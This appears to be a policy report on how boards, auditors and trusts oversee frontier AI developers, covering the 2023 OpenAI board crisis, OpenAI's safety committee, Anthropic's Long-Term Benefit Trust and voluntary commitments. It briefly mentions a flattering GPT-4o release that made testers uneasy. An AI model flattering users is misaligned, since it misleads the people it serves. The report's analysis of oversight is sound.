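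Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, pointed out that the Accord does not define who may carry out these assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with checks of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to examine only a few safeguards and then issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of all of them. This resembles the agreement not to inspect that Bac and Kucuksenel modelled, except that here a contract makes the arrangement look legitimate.

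Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on auditors' work. Another working auditor makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argues that credible standards would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, sloppier competitors. Both have a commercial interest in such standards. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and qualification rules could keep newcomers out of the market. The proposals are still sensible, and the disclosure requirement would apply to firms like Schellman too.

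Donors fund METR, so it does not need developers' fees, but it does depend on developers for access to their models. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it this access, along with free use of the models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped how it worked. A guaranteed right of access would do more for METR's independence than a larger budget.

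No existing group is qualified for the whole job. Audit firms know how to trace a decision through a company's records and test whether a control worked, which suits them to process audits. They would struggle to judge whether a survey of 16 researchers is any evidence about automated research. METR's staff can judge that, but they have less experience auditing a large company's controls. A developer needs both, and its contracts should specify which questions each will answer. Otherwise, a company that hires a single audit firm to meet the December deadline will probably get a process audit, and its board may mistake that for a finding that the models are safe.

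## What the board is told

Directors learn most of what they know about a model from executives, who speak to the board regularly, while auditors may visit only once a year. They usually decide what goes into the board's papers, who presents them and how long the discussion lasts. Executives may also lose a launch if the papers alarm the directors.

### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

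A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and the two jobs conflict. Adams and Ferreira (2007) modelled this conflict in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the directors to interfere. Independent directors monitor more strictly, so the chief executive may tell them less. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes serve a company better than an independent one.

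A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the chief executive values the board's advice on a plan at 2 points and loses 10 points if the board overrules it. Sharing the plan is worthwhile only if

A > p × C

where A is the value of the advice, p is the chance that an informed board overrules the plan, and C is the cost to the chief executive if it does. A friendly board that overrules 10 per cent of the plans it hears about costs the chief executive 1 point on average, so the chief executive shares the plan. A strict board that would overrule 30 per cent costs 3 points, so the chief executive keeps quiet. The friendly board then stops one plan in ten and the strict board stops none, because it never hears of them.

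This argument for friendly boards is weaker at an AI developer. The chief executive shares information to get advice, and most directors can offer little advice on whether a hacking test was sound. If A is close to zero, the chief executive will tell even a friendly board nothing. The model also leaves disclosure up to the chief executive. If a rule requires that directors receive the evaluators' results, a board can be strict without losing information.

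Directors can also be hostile to management for bad reasons. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) notes that some chief executives think their directors are too aggressive and mainly want to protect their own reputations, though the more common worry is that directors side uncritically with management. It cites OpenAI's brief removal of its chief executive in 2023 as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship.

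### Notify, brief, consult or ask for approval

When a company says its board is "involved" in releases, it could mean any of four things. Anthropic's policy contains an example of each.

| What management does | What a director can do | Example at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notifies the board of a decision | Ask questions and object, usually too late to change it | The board receives a Risk Report that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have approved |
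| Briefs it on plans or evidence | Spot gaps and ask for more | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) hears regularly about training, tests and safeguards |
| Consults it before deciding | Argue for a different choice, which management may reject | The board gives its views on who should review a Risk Report |
| Asks for its approval | Refuse, delay or set conditions | The board and the LTBT must both approve a report that relies heavily on the risks from rivals' models |

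Whether a briefing comes before or after a decision matters more than how detailed it is. Directors who can delay a launch can use even a rough briefing if they get it two weeks beforehand, but a briefing the day after helps them only with the next model, however good it is. Approval is the strongest of the four powers, but directors who approve a release based on a one-page summary take responsibility for a decision they barely understand.

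### OpenAI before November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and was supposed to put the company's public mission ahead of profit. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some of those directors have since described what he did not tell them, first in interviews and then under oath in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission.

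The best-known example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said in a May 2024 interview that the board had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She repeated this in a video deposition that a trial jury saw in May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she hadn't been surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things."

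Two other former directors gave similar testimony. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness. But Tasha McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

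Altman appears to accept the basic fact but dispute Toner's interpretation of it. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review of her claims, quotes his explanation that ChatGPT was a "low-key" research release. The model behind it had been available for about eight months, and he said he had talked a lot with the board about a wider release plan. The review also cites a report that when OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000. It concludes that Toner's claim is true but not clearly serious, since nobody has shown that Altman broke a rule the board had set.

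This is a fair defence against a charge of deliberate concealment. It is also a good reason not to let executives decide which launches are important enough to mention, because nobody in the betting pool predicted how successful ChatGPT would be. A rule that directors be told in advance about every new public product would have covered it, whatever anyone expected.

A second dispute, over safety approvals for GPT-4, is more serious because it involves a false statement and not just silence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Directors are probably less likely to ask about approvals when they are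 told that everything has passed than when they are told nothing.

Toner was less specific in the 2024 interview, where she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore could not know how well those processes were working. Altman replied that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events. The public evidence for her claim consists mostly of testimony and insider accounts. But there should be a record of how many enhancements a committee has approved, and if the directors had received its written decisions, they could have checked the number themselves.

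Altman also did not tell the directors about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, according to the same summary of Hagey's book. In a letter to him, the US legislators Warren and Trahan cited the test among reports that OpenAI's leadership had put profits ahead of safety. The test is weak evidence for that claim, since Microsoft went ahead without approval. OpenAI's directors still needed to know that a partner could bypass a safety check they were counting on. Management should have to report such a breach to the board whether an employee or a partner committed it.

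The directors might not have got a better answer from another executive. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyers put a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo to Schizer, a governance expert, who said that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened, Piedmont Exedra reported. The lawyers had asked him to assume the facts, so his testimony is not evidence that the allegation is true.

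Former directors said in court that they had removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW.

### What the outside lawyers found

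After Altman's return, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

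Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, cited these findings in reply to Toner's interview, but they concern why the old board acted, not whether Altman had kept it properly informed. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misreports safety approvals without believing that any product is dangerous. WilmerHale also accepted that the old board's public statement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors, accurately gave the board's reasons. The summary is therefore compatible with Toner's account but does not confirm it.

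OpenAI did not publish the full report, and some of its later directors may not have heard the findings in detail. In *OpenAI #16*, TheZvi quotes a New Yorker investigation in which Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. An unnamed source called this "an absolute, outright lie". If the source is right, some directors are overseeing Altman without having heard what investigators learned about his dealings with earlier directors.

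Toner's interview also suggests that the old board had lacked private contact with senior staff. She called Altman the directors' "main conduit" to the company. In October 2023, two executives began telling the directors about experiences with him that they had not felt comfortable sharing before, and sent them screenshots and documents. The directors seem to have learned a great deal in the few weeks after these conversations began.

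The directors then acted quickly, and WilmerHale found that they did so without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Routine private meetings would make both problems less likely, because staff could speak to a director before a crisis, and directors would have time to check a complaint and hear the chief executive's side.

### What directors hear now

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) requires company leadership to brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can delay a release, so the briefing presumably comes before it, but OpenAI has not promised a minimum number of days between the two. It also has not defined a "major" release, and ChatGPT, which launched as a low-key research release, might not have counted as one.

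The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and how models behave after release. OpenAI says the committee will have "regular engagement" with members of the safety and security teams. This could include private conversations with evaluators, but the company does not say that executives will be absent. The full board gets periodic briefings.

At Anthropic, directors normally see a Risk Report, with staff feedback on it, only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. If Anthropic has begun using a powerful model internally since the previous report, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This helps the company learn from past decisions but gives directors no say in them.

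Anthropic's directors may also have to read the report before outside reviewers have commented on it. The company shares it with any external reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the LTBT, and asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review first, which would let directors ask management about the reviewers' criticisms while considering the report.

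| Case | When directors hear | What they get | Evaluators without management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, launch of ChatGPT | After, from Twitter, by former directors' accounts | Nothing from management about the launch itself | No sign of it |
| OpenAI, major release today | Before, presumably | A briefing by leadership on the safety evaluations | Contact with safety staff, but no promise of privacy |
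| Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report | After approval | The decision, the full report and internal feedback | Not specified |
| Anthropic, report that relies on rivals' risks | Before the company goes ahead | A report that needs their approval | Not specified |

OpenAI's arrangement is better for stopping a dangerous launch. Anthropic's lets directors compare the report with what staff said about it, so it is better for finding out whether management has been candid. A company could easily get both benefits by sending the staff's criticisms to the directors before the launch decision.

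A board's safety committee could easily arrange to meet privately with the head of evaluations before every major release. The New York Stock Exchange already requires the audit committees of its listed companies to meet periodically with internal and outside auditors, separately from management. If the safety committee's meetings are scheduled routinely, nobody has to explain why they asked for one.

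Directors also get more out of a briefing if they understand the subject. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a board role to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former employee who had advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to the Foundation, however, he is a full member of its own board and of the SSC, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. In Adams and Ferreira's model, his expertise is a reason to tell him more, because he can give better advice than most directors, but also a reason to tell him less, because he is more likely to notice a problem.

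### A board paper on one release

Directors need a short paper that sets out what they are deciding and what could be wrong with the evidence. In the invented case described earlier, tests two weeks before launch suggest that a model could help a team create a new biological weapon. The paper for that case might look like this.

| Part | What the paper would say |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Release to everyone in two weeks, release only to vetted laboratories, or wait six weeks |
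| Thresholds crossed | Novel biological weapons: evaluators cannot rule it out |
| Results, with uncertainty | Experts judged 12 of 40 answers useful to a specialist team, or 30 per cent, with a plausible range of about 18 to 45 per cent |
| Tests not run | A laboratory study, which would take six weeks |
| Dissent | Two of the five biologists recommend waiting, and their reasons are attached in their own words |
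| Deviations from policy | Staff tested an earlier version of the model because the final one arrived late |

The uncertainty matters most when the results are good. A model that fails a dangerous task in all 30 attempts could still succeed nearly 10 per cent of the time, since a model with that success rate has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row. After 300 failures and no successes, the same reasoning lowers the highest plausible success rate to about 1 per cent. A director told only that there were "no successes" cannot tell these two results apart.

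Directors will rarely notice a missing test by themselves. For example, before OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, a board paper could have stated that nobody had tested it for sycophancy. That would have explained why the testers who felt uneasy about the model had no numbers to support them.

In the section on deviations, management should ask the directors to accept or reject each one. OpenAI's management may have had good reasons for choosing a narrower pause for Astra than the company's framework required, but it should have named the rule in a board paper, described the departure and asked the directors whether they agreed.

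Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports are a good starting point. A report must cover the threats the company considered, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also disclose noteworthy changes from the safeguards described in the previous report. The rules do not require a list of tests that staff wanted to run but could not. Directors also normally receive the report after the decision has been made, so it contains no request for them to act on.

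Executives can also bury bad news by sending the board too much material. A part-time director who gets a 186-page report the day before a meeting will probably read only the summary, so whoever writes it has a lot of power over what the board learns. The head of evaluations should write the summary, in three or four pages, and attach the full report. The chief executive could add a reply but not edit the text. Directors should have the summary at least a week before the launch. If they are not being asked to make a decision, they should find out who has already made it.

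## Whether the board is free and able to act

Directors who receive a clear warning before a launch can still fail to act on it. They may have money or friendships at stake, or they may not understand the test results. If they do decide to stop the launch, investors, staff or a controlling owner may undo the decision.

A company can reduce the first two problems by choosing its directors well. The third is harder to reduce because it depends on who can replace the directors and who can cripple the company by leaving.

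### OpenAI in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it looked unusually well placed to enforce the decision. Because the directors sat on the board of a non-profit, investors could not vote them out. The four directors who acted included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. They understood the technology, though they knew too little about what was happening inside the company. The three who did not work for OpenAI owned no shares in it.

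The board's decision to remove Altman lasted four days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of the staff had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

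On 21 November, Altman agreed to return. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted to remove Altman, stayed on. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman regained his board seat the following March. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) concludes that mechanisms for overseeing AI companies "may not be as powerful as they appear".

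OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody legally overruled them. But the staff could have moved to Microsoft and left the directors in charge of a company with almost no employees. Any developer that depends on a few hundred scarce specialists has the same weakness, whatever control its charter gives the board.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can hold back a dangerous model. The outside lawyers said the dispute was not about safety, and the directors told staff very little about their reasons. Employees who would resign over the sudden loss of a popular chief executive might well accept a six-week delay if they could read the test results that led to it. This is a good reason to give directors the power to delay a single release, so they do not have to choose between doing nothing and removing the chief executive.

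### From an advisory panel to an independent committee

OpenAI's new board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, and its membership and powers have changed several times since.

| Date | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five senior staff | Make recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Four directors from outside management, with Zico Kolter as chair | Oversee launches and delay a release |
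| October 2025 | Kolter now sits only on the non-profit's board | Require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change |

The committee initially had little independence from OpenAI. Six of the nine members that OpenAI (2024) named worked for the company, including its chief scientist and its heads of security and preparedness. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and then advise the full board. Altman was a member, so he helped to review arrangements that he ran and then, as a director, received the committee's advice.

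That review led OpenAI to remove Altman and the other staff from the committee. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new framework setting out what a model must achieve before launch. Approving these criteria would give the committee some influence over every release, including those it never discusses.

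Nakasone, who had led US Cyber Command, gave the committee expertise in hacking, but Kolter was its only machine learning researcher until September 2026, when Christiano joined. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation says he is keeping his US government post but will recuse himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

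Christiano has also said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. OpenAI would probably have chosen someone else if it had wanted a docile committee.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The committee gained its strongest powers when OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state governments to restructure. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the plan, OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to turn its business into a more conventional company and its non-profit into a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, examined the restructuring for about a year.

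They let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. In return they obtained 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026). Some are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, and others are in a statement from Delaware. Three of them bear directly on whether the board can act:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the exclusive right to appoint and remove the directors of the business.
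- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The SSC stays with the Foundation and can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", in the words of Delaware News (2025).

The committee can use this last power even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. That power would have been useful with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which made some expert testers uneasy but broke no threshold, so a committee that could act only on a broken threshold would have had no grounds for delaying it.

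Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But OpenAI has now promised two state officials that the committee will have those powers, so it would be harder for OpenAI to withdraw them quietly. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of major governance changes (Mondaq, *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*).

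The agreements do less to free directors from financial temptation. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter and Christiano are exceptions because they are only observers on that board.

The Foundation also has a large stake in OpenAI's success. It received about 26 per cent of the business, worth $130 billion at the time, according to LAist. If OpenAI were valued at $1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $260 billion. A director with no shares might still hesitate to delay a profitable model, because a higher share price would give the Foundation more to spend on good causes.

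The rule that directors may consider only the mission excludes revenue as a reason for a launch, but directors can still disagree about what serves the mission. A director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and approve the launch for that reason. That director might reach the same decision as one who cared only about revenue. The minutes should therefore record how a release serves the mission, so that the attorneys general can later judge whether the argument was serious.

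### Has the committee ever stopped a model?

The public has no confirmed example of the SSC blocking or delaying a release. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether it had ever done so, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns that the company's researchers had raised. The decision suggests that OpenAI's management will sometimes hold back a finished model, but it is not evidence that the committee can force management to do so.

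An empty record of interventions is hard to interpret. The committee's power may lead executives to fix problems before it has to intervene, or the committee may have approved everything it saw. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing each year how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and how often it required changes. These figures would reveal no technical secrets.

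The committee would also be stronger with its own staff. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about the new arrangements, especially if the committee could hire people. Without staff of their own, its members have to rely on OpenAI's employees to find the flaws in OpenAI's evidence. Even two or three analysts who answered only to Kolter could read the raw results and talk to the testers before each major launch.

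### What a public benefit corporation allows

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors have strong reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and against a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

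Suppose a six-week delay would cost a company $2 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The directors of a public benefit corporation can accept that loss to protect strangers, and they don't have to show that stockholders will eventually gain from it. But the law requires them only to balance the interests and doesn't prescribe the result, so they can also weigh the same facts and launch on time.

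Members of the public can't vote out a public benefit corporation's directors or sue them for misjudging the balance between stockholders' interests and the public's. When Anthropic explained in 2023 why it wanted more than this legal form, it wrote that the form permits directors to protect the public but does not make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to protect it.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI began with that status but had dropped it by May 2024, before it became part of SpaceX. OpenAI's agreements with the two states go further than the status requires by excluding stockholders' financial interests from safety decisions, while Anthropic's directors may still consider those interests.

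### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to supply the accountability that its legal form lacks. The trust has seats for five trustees and owns a special Class T share, which has no economic value but lets the trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. If those four delayed a profitable model, ordinary stockholders could not vote them out.

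Anthropic expects the board to make the major decisions and the trustees to concentrate on long-range questions, such as whether executives have good reasons to test models carefully. The company must also notify the trustees of certain important actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Apart from their say over some Risk Reports, the trustees' main power is to choose and remove directors, which is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

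Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management does not formally choose them. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker. He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could protect the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

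Trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, which makes them freer than most corporate directors. But *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason not to antagonise the people who would offer it. The trust could solve this by barring trustees from working for Anthropic until two years after they leave the trust.

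The trustees have less AI expertise than might be expected. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first five trustees but no longer serves. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The trustees could answer much of this criticism by filling the fifth seat with someone who has evaluated frontier models.

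### The founders' vote and the seventh seat

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and on 19 November it became a listed company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) introduced another special share, called Class F, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

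| Seats | Who elects them | Directors in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| Three | Stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1 per cent of the vote | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi |

The trust's majority is only one seat, and that seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving the trust's directors and the others with three votes each. As loops points out, the rules in force before the listing let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by appointing a fourth director, so the weakness was partly due to their own delay.

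The founders also have a way to challenge one of the four directors the trust chooses. According to iFeng's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve that director, or the trust's removal of that director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. The trust's directors outnumber the others by one, so a dispute over that director could decide whether the trust has a majority.

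Employees might use such a vote to protect safety, because many joined Anthropic out of concern about AI. But OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly supported their chief executive in 2023, when they had valuable shares and a popular leader to lose. Anthropic's employees could easily be in the same position.

The Class F share has some limits. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public stockholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once the company that owns it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. When all seven founders are members, four can decide how it votes, and if only three were left, two apparently could.

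The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but this would not reduce their voting power. Lichtenberg's figures imply that each owns about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic, or roughly $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. After the gift, each would still have about $4 billion, and so a large financial interest in the company.

### Is the trust too weak?

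Critics doubt that the trust could resist a determined group of founders or investors. When Anthropic announced the trust, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the size of that majority. loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

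The founders' new share could help or hurt the trust. If its votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors cannot weaken the trust without the founders, but the founders would already have half the votes if they tried to weaken it themselves. Outsiders need to see the exact thresholds to judge which effect matters more.

Critics also question whether the directors would dare to act. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, has said that directors elected by the trust still owe duties to stockholders, and that what happened at OpenAI could never happen at Anthropic. He meant this as reassurance, but critics took it to mean that the board could not dismiss a chief executive if doing so would hurt profits. The law probably constrains directors less than that, since those who honestly weigh stockholders' interests can still decide that the public's interests matter more. However, it would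 be a serious problem if the directors themselves believed they lacked this power.

Anthropic answers in part that the trust is an experiment. It did not present the trust as an example for others, and it defended the override as a way to fix mistakes in an untested design. It also expects commercial success and public benefit to coincide in most everyday decisions, and the trust to matter mainly in extreme cases. In the stock-market filing, quoted by KSL, Anthropic argued that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

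The case for an adjustable design was strong in 2023, when Anthropic was small and nobody had tried anything similar. It is weaker now that the company is worth more than a trillion dollars, because anyone who wants to remove the trust has far more to gain. The argument about the founders is reasonable as long as they remain careful, but a check on power has to work when the people in charge are wrong. Still, the trust gives people with no financial stake in Anthropic the power to appoint a majority of its board, an arrangement most developers lack. It needs a full set of directors, more technical knowledge and published rules.

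Anthropic's board has also set up a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. A drug executive has useful experience with products that need safety approval before sale, but neither man is an AI researcher. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make the final decision on a dangerous model.

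### Companies with a controlling owner

Under American stock-exchange rules, a company is "controlled" if one person, group or other company has more than half the votes in electing its directors. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some rules on independence. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, and has used the exemption to put its president on the nominating committee. The label therefore covers both companies controlled by disinterested trustees and those controlled by a billionaire founder, although a director's position is very different in each.

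Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta and holds most of its shareholder votes, and Elon Musk is in the same position at SpaceX. Directors at either company can vote to stop a release, but the chief executive they oppose can replace them, however honest and expert they are.

| Company | Who can replace directors who block a release | Do they gain financially from the release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The Foundation does, through its stake |
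| Anthropic, four seats | The trust, with a possible employee vote on one seat | No |
| Anthropic, three seats | Mainly the founders | Yes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Yes |
| SpaceX | Musk | Yes |
| Alphabet | Mainly its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held about half the votes | Yes |

A controlling owner can also make caution easier. An ordinary chief executive who delays a model for six months may lose their job, whereas Zuckerberg could ignore complaints from investors for as long as he liked. But caution then depends on one person's judgement. If Musk underestimates a danger, SpaceX's directors can argue with him, but they cannot be sure that any decision they make will last. Regulators and outside auditors therefore matter more at such a company than at one whose board can stand up to management.

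These arrangements are becoming more common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

Several layers of management separate Google DeepMind from the directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Its concerns would normally pass through Google's management to Alphabet's chief executive, who sits on the board. Google's safety framework does not guarantee that a finding about a dangerous model will reach any non-executive director, and the board of such a large company could easily leave one model's test results off its crowded agenda. Alphabet could fix this by naming a board committee that must be told, before release, about any model that crosses a danger threshold.

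## What binds a developer to its arrangements

In September 2026 Google signed the White House Accord, under which an independent committee of a company's directors receives reports on the risks of its frontier models. The value of such a promise depends largely on what happens to a company that breaks it, and the Accord provides for no fine or lawsuit if Alphabet, Google's parent company, never sets up the committee.

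### Five degrees of commitment

| Commitment | Who can change it | What happens if the company breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private policy | Management, without telling anyone | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it | A team's internal testing schedule |
| Published framework | The company | Public criticism and, in some places, a fine | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* |
| Public pledge | The signatories, any of whom can walk away | Embarrassment in front of the government, customers and rivals | The White House Accord |
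| Agreement with an authority | Both sides | An official with legal powers may act | OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general |
| Statute | The legislature | A fine or a court order | California's SB 53 |

A commitment lower in the table is harder to escape, but it may not require more of the company. A private rule that every launch needs the head of evaluations' approval constrains a company far more, while it lasts, than a statute that only requires the company to describe its governance, even if the statute carries a heavy fine.

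California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, so developers now face a legal penalty for breaking some promises they once made voluntarily.

### What the published frameworks promise

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published a comparison of these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

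Governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice, with the median company scoring 20 per cent and a composite of the best scoring 75 per cent. Each practice in that composite has already been adopted by at least one developer, so the others cannot easily argue that it is impractical.

The 12 companies promised least about who would check their work. Eight scored zero on having a dedicated risk executive. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 per cent each for mentioning a related role without describing it, and Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

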